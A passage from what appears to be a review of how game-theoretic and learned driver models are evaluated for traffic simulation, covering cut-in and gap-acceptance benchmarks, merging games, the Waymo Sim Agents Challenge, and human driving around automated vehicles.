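Song points out that the models were tuned to detect rare cut-ins, which lowered their accuracy, and prefers the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, with recall, the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted. F1 scores should also be compared with a baseline. Always predicting "cut-in" scores 0.35, which is better than Song's most accurate model at 0.33 but worse than two of the other models, at 0.39 and 0.45.

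Three of the four models, including those two, are barely game-theoretic, because they assume that cutting in is worth the same whether or not the other driver yields. The other driver's choice therefore has no effect on the calculation, and each model is in effect a logistic regression with limits on its weights. The results may be useful for predicting cut-ins, but they can't show that drivers anticipate each other.

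**Missing or distorted probabilities.** A researcher can avoid an infinite loss for a game that returns a single action by giving its predictions a probability equal to its accuracy on the training data. If the game is right 92% of the time in both training and testing, its log loss is 0.279 per decision and it is 37% complete in the on-ramp example. Other models give probabilities that their developers have deliberately distorted. Song's training method puts extra weight on cut-ins, which helps the models detect them but makes the log-likelihood worse because the models overestimate how often cut-ins happen.

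For comparison, Song used a lane-changing game that another Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They had reported an accuracy of more than 91.5% on NGSIM, but Song got 59.8% after refitting the game to highD. The drop does not prove that the original result was wrong, because Song was predicting cut-ins, which are harder to predict than lane changes in general. It does show that an accuracy figure from one study may not hold for a different task and dataset.

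Even the comparison within Song's study is doubtful. The older game has a precision of 4.4%, against 51.0% for the best new model. But if 21.5% of the older game's test cases were cut-ins, as Song reports for the data, the recall figures in the same table imply that its precision was about 29%. Either the table contains an error or the models were tested on different mixes of cases.

The problem is not limited to game models. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews models in which evidence builds up until a road user acts, a mechanism that Markkula and colleagues' model also includes. Researchers have judged these models by information criteria, by prediction errors or just by whether the predicted pattern resembles the observed one. Six of the reviewed publications did not estimate the evidence-accumulation parameters from the data they analysed.

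Some models use information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. De Roodt, for instance, took each driver's preferred speed from the maximum in the recording. Researchers also tend to try many versions of their own model but only one or two of each competing model, and this uneven tuning is harder to spot.

Song describes making one prediction per event, but the published procedure makes one at every time step. Each event lasts at least a second and Song uses ten measurements a second, so the 294,514 test samples come from at most about 29,000 events, and probably far fewer. Predictions at neighbouring time steps within an event aren't independent, and long events count for more than short ones.

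### Gap acceptance and logistic regression

Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, tried to remove several of these obstacles. They noted that models of yes-or-no driving decisions had no shared benchmark, and built a framework that tests any such model on the same data, at the same moment and with the same scores. If a model predicts trajectories, the framework counts those in which the driver accepts the gap and converts the count into a probability.

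The tests covered lane changes from highD, roundabout entries from rounD and left turns from a driving simulator. They compared six models, none of them game-theoretic: logistic regression, two other binary models, two large neural networks that predict trajectories (Trajectron++ and AgentFormer) and a combination of the other five.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen accepted gap as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression had the best AUC in all 16 tests with randomly chosen cases, but in only two of the 16 tests on the most unusual behaviour, the shortest gaps that drivers accepted and the longest they rejected. Every model tended to do worse on these unusual cases than on the random ones. The researchers advise caution because the datasets were small and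 they compared few models.

The lane-change data also show the problem of easy decisions. Drivers rejected 83% of the gaps in the full dataset, but many of these drivers may never have intended to change lanes. When the researchers kept only drivers who showed some sign of wanting to change lanes, accuracy fell while AUC rose.

The simulator recordings of left turns begin when the gap opens, so a model that needs ten past positions has to predict later than one that needs two. By then some cars may have started to move, which reveals their drivers' decisions. If a researcher compared a ten-position model with a two-position game on these data, the ten-position model could do better partly because it predicted later.

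The follow-up paper *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) used the same framework to compare Markkula and colleagues' cognitive model, the model in the benchmark most like a driver game, with logistic regression and Trajectron++. All the models received only two past positions per vehicle, because the cognitive model can't use more.

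The cognitive model had the lowest average displacement error on roundabout entries, at 1.08 m, compared with 1.33 m for logistic regression and 1.43 m for Trajectron++. This score is hard to interpret because the cognitive model and logistic regression predict whether a driver accepts the gap, and the framework used Trajectron++ to turn those predictions into trajectories. The cognitive model also predicted when the driver would enter, which probably lowered its error.

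On the other scores, the cognitive model was significantly better than logistic regression in one of eight comparisons on random test cases and significantly worse in two. On the test cases with the most unusual behaviour, it was better in six of eight comparisons and worse in none. This is good evidence for building theory into a model, because models have to extrapolate to predict unusual behaviour.

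The cognitive model's advantage over logistic regression is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers tried 16 versions of the cognitive model and picked the two that did best on the same test sets. They made no such selection for logistic regression.

They also compared versions in which both drivers respond to each other with versions in which the driver with right of way keeps their speed. Across 88 comparisons with random test cases, the interactive version was significantly better in 7% and significantly worse in 2%. On the strangest behaviour, it was better in 7% and worse in 22%. Simulating the other driver's responses therefore rarely improved the results and sometimes made them worse. The comparison doesn't test anticipation, because even in the non-interactive version the driver deciding about the gap forms beliefs about what the other driver wants.

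### Three merging games against a rule from 1986

A simulator needs more than accurate single decisions. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) tests three merging games in the same simulator and compares them with Gipps's 1986 lane-changing rule, in which drivers look for a safe gap and expect no cooperation. The games are the 2007 model by Liu and colleagues, a 2018 game by Yu, Tseng and Langari, and Kang and Rakha's repeated game.

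The simulation recreated the I-80 motorway in three 15-minute periods, with 20 runs of each. For each period, the researchers compared four averages with the NGSIM recordings: the number of merges, the speed on the acceleration lane, the time spent there and the total time in the simulation.

| Model | Crashes per run, 4:00–4:15 pm | Crashes per run, 5:00–5:15 pm | Crashes per run, 5:15–5:30 pm | Comparisons in which it was closest to the recording |
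|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.1 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 85.0 | 34.5 | 37.2 | 5 |
| Kang and Rakha | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3 |

The real traffic had no crashes, but the game model whose simulated drivers crashed most often was also the one that most often came closest to the recorded averages. Matching averages is therefore a poor guide to whether simulated drivers behave realistically. All four models also passed a standard engineering test of total traffic volume, but the researchers had set the number of vehicles and their target speeds from the recordings, which made a pass very likely.

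Merging positions were more informative. Most real drivers used nearly the whole acceleration lane, while simulated drivers in every model tried to merge as soon as the rules allowed.

In heavy traffic on a shorter, 40 m acceleration lane, the games of Liu and Yu moved about 10,000 vehicles an hour but had about 800 crashes an hour, while the rule moved 7,300 vehicles an hour without any crashes.

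Some of these crashes may come from how the researchers rebuilt the games. Kang and Rakha's paper left out some details, which the researchers filled in. They also replaced some of the acceleration values in the other two games, and let Yu's drivers know each other's aggressiveness directly instead of estimating it. Kang and Rakha's game had an advantage on I-80 because its developers had fitted it to NGSIM data.

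Solernou and colleagues report that the number of near-collisions in the simulations correlated with the number in the recordings, most strongly for Liu's game (0.58). They had only three recorded periods and repeated each recorded count 20 times to match the simulated runs, so the correlation is based on three real observations, too few to rank the models.

### Textbook planners and learned driving

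Simple rules have also done well against neural networks in tests of automated driving, where the task is to drive a car rather than predict what a person will do. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) took UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan, and replaced only the part that chooses the plan. The 16 replacements were standard methods, such as searching a grid for a path and then optimising the speed along it. All 16 received the same detected cars and forecasts as UniAD's own planner, and no extra information.

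In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders photorealistic scenes from real drives, nine of the 16 planners beat UniAD's planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. Look tuned the planners on other data and used the same settings in HUGSIM, so the gain does not come from tuning on the test. One learned model scored higher on the same scenarios, with 44.9.

The best planner gained 18.8 points when the other car stood still and 17.8 when it was oncoming. When the other car steered at the vehicle under test, the change was −1.0, within the margin of error. The forecasts did not include the swerve, so a planner that relied on them had no advantage. Similarly, *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners did well on an earlier benchmark whose simulated traffic reacted in simple ways, but lost their advantage in more realistic reactive traffic. A simple driver model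 may likewise look good on a motorway recording mainly because few of the recorded drivers had to negotiate.

### A fair comparison and what it costs

No shared benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a game-theoretic driver model. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), a platform for trajectory prediction, may be the most suitable place to add one. It gives models a common interface to several datasets, enforces the same training and testing conditions, and accepts models that predict several road users jointly. Its first experiments suggest that joint prediction matters for interactions, which is also the main reason to use a game-theoretic model.

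A fair test of a merging or turning game could go as follows:

1. Choose the decision and the moment of prediction before fitting anything, for example whether the through driver yields, predicted when the merging car is 4 seconds from the end of the ramp.
2. Give every model the same measurements, all from before that moment.
3. Keep each encounter entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and test on at least one site that no model has seen.
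4. Allow every model, including the baselines, the same number of attempts at tuning, using only the training data.
5. Score one probability per encounter by log-likelihood. If a game gives a single action, attach an error rate estimated from the training data.
6. Report completeness measured from the observed frequency and again from logistic regression, both for all encounters and for contested ones. To avoid using the outcome, define an encounter as contested if the cars would arrive within a second of each other at constant speed.
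7. Let the models drive in closed loop and count the crashes.

Comparing models takes a lot of work. Researchers have to rebuild rival game models from papers that may omit details, as Solernou and colleagues found. Some models are also slow to fit. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues had to make a cognitive model about 10,000 times faster before they could train and test it on most datasets. A 2022 benchmark left out another type of decision model because it took too long to train.

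The greatest difficulty may be getting enough data. Suppose a game's loss is on average 0.02 lower than that of logistic regression, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the difference between encounters. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% level takes about 1,800 independent test encounters. The roundabout data in the 2022 benchmark contain 1,579 gaps, and the researchers used a fifth of them, about 316, for testing. A sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more. In the on-ramp example, the loss of logistic regression is only 0.04 higher than that of a perfect model.

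## Using fitted models in simulation with automated vehicles

If a game-theoretic model predicted thousands of held-out merges better than logistic regression, that would show only that it predicts well from recorded situations. In a simulator, the model's own earlier output becomes its input. Each simulated car moves, the others respond to its new position, and after a few seconds none of the cars is where any recorded driver was.

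### How small errors grow

If a model's acceleration is 0.1 m/s² too high on average, the simulated car is 5 cm off one second after starting from a recorded position. After 8 seconds without being reset to the recorded data, it is 3.2 m off, because the position error grows with the square of the time. A car-following rule limits this error, since a car that gets too close to the one ahead will brake.

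Another weakness of learned models is that they have only learned what to do in situations like those in their training data. Suppose that in familiar situations a model makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second, and that a mistake takes it into an unfamiliar situation where it keeps making mistakes. On average, it goes wrong in about 3.2 of the 80 steps in 8 seconds of driving, and in about a quarter of the steps in a minute. An open-loop test puts the model back into a recorded situation after every step, so the same model goes wrong in an average of only 0.08 of 80 steps.

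A game-theoretic model is partly protected when a simulation produces situations that nobody recorded, because its payoffs, such as a driver's dislike of collisions, still apply. But recordings may not show how much weight to give that dislike, and in Khakpour and colleagues' closed-loop tests, changing one such weight lowered the collision rate in tight conflicts from 43% to 12%.

Rare conflicts matter most in a safety test but barely affect a model's average prediction score. Suppose one merge in 10,000 becomes a serious conflict in which nearly every real driver brakes hard, but a model gives hard braking a probability of 1%. A simulator using this model would turn almost all of those conflicts into crashes. However, the error adds 4.6 to the log loss of that merge but less than 0.0005 to the average over all merges. In the earlier example, detecting a difference about forty times as large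 took 1,800 encounters.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public test of simulated traffic comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain that replayed cars look far too aggressive because they never leave their recorded path, while cars that follow rules like the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating. They wanted to encourage simulated road users that fall in between.

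The challenge works as follows:

1. The entrant receives one second of a recorded scene, with the map and the positions of up to 128 cars, pedestrians and cyclists.
2. The entrant's model simulates the next 8 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. It does this 32 times, which gives 32 possible futures.
3. At each step, the automated car and the rest of the traffic may respond to everyone's past positions but not to each other's current move. This separation should allow a tester to replace the automated car's software later.
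4. For each road user, the scoring program calculates measures such as speed and distance to the nearest object. It makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the recorded value.
5. The program averages these probabilities over time, measures and scenes. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall into the same histogram bin as its recorded speed, that speed has a likelihood of 0.25. If the car collides in 2 of the 32 simulated futures but did not collide in the recording, the recorded outcome has a likelihood of about 0.94.

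The scoring does not require a simulated car to brake at exactly the same moment as the recorded one, so even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. The table gives the main 2023 scores, including Waymo's own baselines.

| Simulated traffic | Score |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.163 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.238 |
| Prediction network, most likely trajectory repeated 32 times | 0.425 |
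| Same network, trajectories drawn according to their probability | 0.472 |
| Best entry | 0.517 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.765 |

The best entry achieved 53% of the possible improvement over the constant-speed baseline. The two network rows in the table differ only in variety, which matters for games that return one trajectory per driver, because they would need 32 different futures to do well. They could produce these by drawing each driver's parameters from a population.

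The network in the table replanned every half second. When it replanned every tenth of a second, its scores fell to 0.291 with the most likely trajectory and 0.365 with varied ones. Each new plan starts from the network's own previous output, so replanning more often feeds errors back more often, whereas a human driver who looks more often should drive better. Montali and colleagues report that models trained in open loop had to replan infrequently to score well. The winner was the only entry trained in closed loop.

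However, slow replanning can make simulated traffic less useful for testing. One entry with a score of 0.470 made a new plan only every two seconds, so it could take up to two seconds to respond when another car started to brake.

The score also has no measure of which car goes first, something a driver game is meant to explain. A simulator could send the wrong car first in many merges and lose points only for the resulting differences in speed, distance and collisions.

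Entrants also simulate the automated car themselves and upload finished trajectories, so the challenge doesn't test how their simulated traffic would react to unfamiliar driving software. Montali and colleagues planned to run submitted models with separate automated-driving software, but the rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page still require trajectories.

The recordings contain few rare events, as Montali and colleagues acknowledge. Several entrants deliberately reduced collisions, for example by discarding simulated futures that contained one. This makes sense for a score based on ordinary driving, but it can remove crashes that the automated car caused, which are the ones a safety test should find.

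### Scores in 2025 and 2026

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. Recent scores are not comparable with those from 2023 because Waymo has since smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration, changed the shapes it uses to detect collisions and added a measure for running red lights. A 2026 score above 0.765 therefore doesn't mean that the simulated traffic is more realistic than a recording.

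*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) introduces a model whose behaviour the user can adjust and compares it with others on the challenge's test scenes. The model scores lower mainly because its agents collide and leave the road, which the paper links to errors building up over the 8 seconds.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains cars by self-play, in which they learn by driving among copies of themselves. Self-play is related to game theory because, if training reached a point where no car could get more reward by changing only its own behaviour, the cars would be at a Nash equilibrium.

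| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1, which generates motion piece by piece, as a language model generates text | 0.7855 | *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* |
| SMART-tiny, a related model | 0.755 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
| Self-play with a little human data | 0.725 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
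| VBD, a diffusion model | 0.7200 | *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* |
| The adjustable model | 0.7145 | *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* |
| Self-play without human data | 0.68 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |

Self-play without human data did worst on the measures of speed, acceleration and turning, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.49 for SMART-R1. Rewards alone did not teach the cars to accelerate like people, and games whose payoffs come from the modeller's judgement may have the same problem. A little human data improved every measure, and adding more hardly changed the overall score.

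SMART-tiny scored higher than either kind of self-play, although its cars crashed more and completed fewer of their trips. Similarly, in Solernou and colleagues' merging test, the game with the most crashes was most often closest to the recorded averages.

Developers have also begun to train on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward when fine-tuning simulated road users. Training this way is legitimate if the test scenes are new, but a high score is then weaker evidence about anything the score does not measure. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* uses the challenge as a case study of whether one number can express how human-like a driving policy is.

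No game-theoretic driver model appears to have entered the challenge. All the 2023 entries built on motion-prediction networks. Computing time is a problem, but probably not the decisive one. The test set has 44,920 scenes, so an entry needs about 1.4 million simulated futures. Khakpour and colleagues' game took 10.4 seconds to solve for four vehicles. At that speed, with a new plan every half second, simulating all the futures would take about three days on 1,000 processor threads.

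Crowded scenes are harder, because they contain many more than four road users, and most of the fitted games have no payoffs for cyclists or pedestrians. An entrant could use a game only for the vehicles in conflict with one another and an ordinary model for everyone else. Comparing the entry's scores with and without the game would then show whether the game made the traffic more realistic.

### Learned agents that use game theory

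Outside the challenge, some researchers have combined learned simulators with equilibrium ideas. One such idea is the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices can depend on each other, as if a traffic light told them whose turn it was. The players are in equilibrium if none of them would do better on average by ignoring the signal and committing to one action in advance.

In the merging game from the first section, suppose the drivers play go/yield in half of their encounters and wait/hold in the other half. Each earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2/7 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A merging driver who switched to always going would average −1, and one who switched to always waiting would average 0.5, so neither change would help. The same is true for the through driver. The drivers never both keep going, which is more realistic than having them choose independently at random.

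But every other split between go/yield and wait/hold is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the probability that the merging car goes can be anything from 0 to 1. Something else, such as recorded driving or the details of the training method, has to determine that probability.

In *Modelling Competitive Behaviors in Autonomous Driving Under Generative World Model*, Qiao, Quan and colleagues first trained a network on recordings to predict how traffic develops. They then trained simulated drivers inside this network, with a reward for reaching their destinations quickly and a penalty for departing from the driving the network had learned. They tested the method on four scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset: wrong-way driving, two busy intersections and a merge at a T-junction.

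The main measure was the equilibrium gap, how much a driver could gain by switching to the best alternative behaviour. The method had a smaller gap than networks that imitate recorded drivers. This shows that the method finds equilibria, but it is weak evidence that the method is realistic, because if people don't play this equilibrium, an accurate imitation of them should have a large gap.

The trained drivers hogged lanes and merged aggressively until they jammed the road. Qiao and colleagues see this as a way to represent rare, dangerous events, and they acknowledge that they left out cooperation. That is a serious omission in a model of merging, because many drivers already on the main road make room for merging cars.

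In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured the realism of simulated drivers that play a quantal response equilibrium, with payoffs that are learned estimates of future reward. They let each model drive for 8 seconds in scenes from Waymo Open Motion and estimated a probability distribution from its trajectories. They then calculated how many bits that distribution needed to encode the recorded driving, where fewer bits mean a better prediction.

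| Model | Bits per action | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response (EvoQRE) | 2.83 | 1.2% |
| VBD | 2.87 | 1.9% |
| Level-k | 2.94 | 1.4% |
| SMART | 3.21 | 2.8% |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | 3.44 | 1.1% |
| Plain imitation | 3.45 | 8.4% |

The coarse correlated equilibrium method reduced collisions but was no more realistic than plain imitation. Quantal response did much better than either. This is encouraging evidence that allowing for errors makes game-playing agents more realistic, and it comes from closed-loop driving, which few tests of driver games include.

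EvoQRE's lead over VBD is only 0.04 bits, which is too small to count for much because each model's result varied by 0.04 to 0.05 bits between training runs. The comparison also ranks VBD above SMART, whereas two models from the SMART family scored higher than VBD on Waymo's measure. Both rankings could be right because the versions differ, but EvoQRE's result doesn't show how it would do in the challenge. The comparison also lacks a version of EvoQRE whose drivers ignore each other's responses, which would directly test whether modeling the game helps.

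Pham and colleagues also varied the precision parameter λ:

| λ | Bits per action | Scenes with a time to collision under 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.96 | 34.2% |
| 5 | 2.85 | 21.6% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 14.7% |
| 15 | 2.88 | 8.1% |

Between λ = 5 and λ = 15, realism differs by only 0.03 bits, but the share of scenes with a close call falls from 21.6% to 8.1%. Someone who chose λ by likelihood alone could end up with nearly three times the realistic share of close calls, or far too few. Pham and colleagues present λ as a control for producing dangerous scenes on demand, but a tester who wants realistic risk should also compare the share of close calls with the share in recordings.

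Pham and colleagues estimated λ from human trajectories and got an average of 7.2, with about 9.1 for motorway merging and 5.4 for unprotected left turns. They interpret the higher value for merging as more rational driving. It could also mean that the learned rewards describe merging better, because λ depends on the size of the payoffs as well as on how carefully people choose.

### Do people drive differently around automated vehicles?

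All the models above were fitted to traffic in which people mostly interacted with other people. If drivers treat an automated vehicle differently, even an accurate model of human traffic will mispredict their behavior around it.

Game theory gives a reason to expect human drivers to behave differently towards automated vehicles than towards other human drivers. In the merging game with λ = 1, a merging driver who thinks the through car is equally likely to yield or hold goes with probability 0.18. If the through car is automated and the driver knows that it always yields, the probability rises to 0.88. A logistic regression fitted to human traffic would predict the same behaviour in both cases if the gaps and speeds were the same.

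Predicting this change would be a good test of a game-theoretic driver model. A researcher could fit the payoffs to encounters between people, change only the belief about the other car, and predict encounters with automated vehicles. A non-strategic model with an adjustable forecast of the other car could also pass, so the test would show the value of modelling beliefs rather than equilibrium.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found a difference on real roads between cut-ins ahead of autonomous vehicles and those ahead of human-driven ones. They searched 25,906 scenes in Waymo Open Motion for cars that moved into a lane just ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars.

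| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in speed does not explain the shorter gaps. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins at similar speeds, the median gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

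They recommend calibrating simulators separately for automated vehicles, and the table supports this. A simulator that used the human-driven figures for both kinds of vehicle would produce too few cut-ins under 10 m ahead of a Waymo, but too many under 5 m. Shortening every gap by 2 m would correct the median but make the shortest gaps even more common.

It is less clear that drivers were taking more risk. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the gap was not closing when the other car entered the lane, and a short gap is less dangerous if the car in front is pulling away. The Waymo typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds.

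The data are also limited because Waymo selected the recorded segments instead of sampling its driving at random. The study doesn't show whether people cut in on Waymos more *often*, because each scene contains one Waymo and usually several other cars.

Other evidence is mixed. According to *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), drivers in one field experiment responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognise them. In another, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps near an automated car, but their car-following behaviour did not change significantly. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a similar Dutch field test that used a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which appears to drive itself but has a human in control. Participants also received positive or negative information about automated vehicles, since expectations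 may change behaviour too.

A modeller needs to know whether human drivers respond to how an automated car looks or how it drives. A car-following model already receives the other car's speed and position, so it may not need changing to handle an unusually smooth leader. If drivers respond to the sensors on the roof, the model needs a new input. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* separates the two effects in a driving simulator by pairing each appearance of the lead car, human-driven or automated, with each driving style.

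Automated vehicles can also make people more cautious. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, a higher share of automated trucks reduced the time drivers spent at short following gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. According to the study, field data on light trucks suggest the opposite, so the effect may not hold on real roads. Preferred gaps also varied more between episodes than between drivers. Giving each simulated driver one fixed set of parameters, as Khakpour and colleagues' game does, would miss the variation between episodes.

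Crash records might show whether shorter gaps lead to more rear-end crashes, but the records for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compare federal reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles with state records of police-reported crashes involving human drivers, and they note that reporting requirements and practices differ. Even a reliable comparison would not separate the behaviour of the drivers behind from the automated vehicle's ability to avoid sudden braking.

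### Showing that a simulation is credible

A manufacturer that uses simulated traffic as safety evidence has to show that the simulation can be trusted. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had issued ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The scheme covers how well an environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it.

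The new UN rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require safety evidence from virtual, track and road testing. Manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. The ISO scheme can support this evidence but doesn't replace the UN requirements.

The three parts of the ISO scheme apply to the whole simulation environment, of which a driver model is only one component. A manufacturer using a driver game would presumably have to compare the game's behaviour with real traffic, document how it chose the parameters and explain why the model suits the situations under test. For example, a merging game fitted to data from Californian motorways in the 2000s would be hard to justify for simulating people who merge in front of a robotaxi.

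Waymo presented a virtual driver called ReD in June 2026. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company built ReD to help its cars avoid accidents and likened it to a behavioural crash dummy. ReD is a reference for what a careful person would do in a dangerous situation, so it lacks the ordinary faults that simulated traffic needs. The "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules is also not a model of realistic traffic.

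None of the game-theoretic studies described here reports that its model has qualified under the ISO scheme or the UN rules, partly because the rules are so new and most of the models are research prototypes not built for approval. The harder problem is the lack of evidence about how the models perform in dangerous encounters. Even the tight conflicts in Khakpour and colleagues' closed-loop tests had no recorded counterparts to compare them with.
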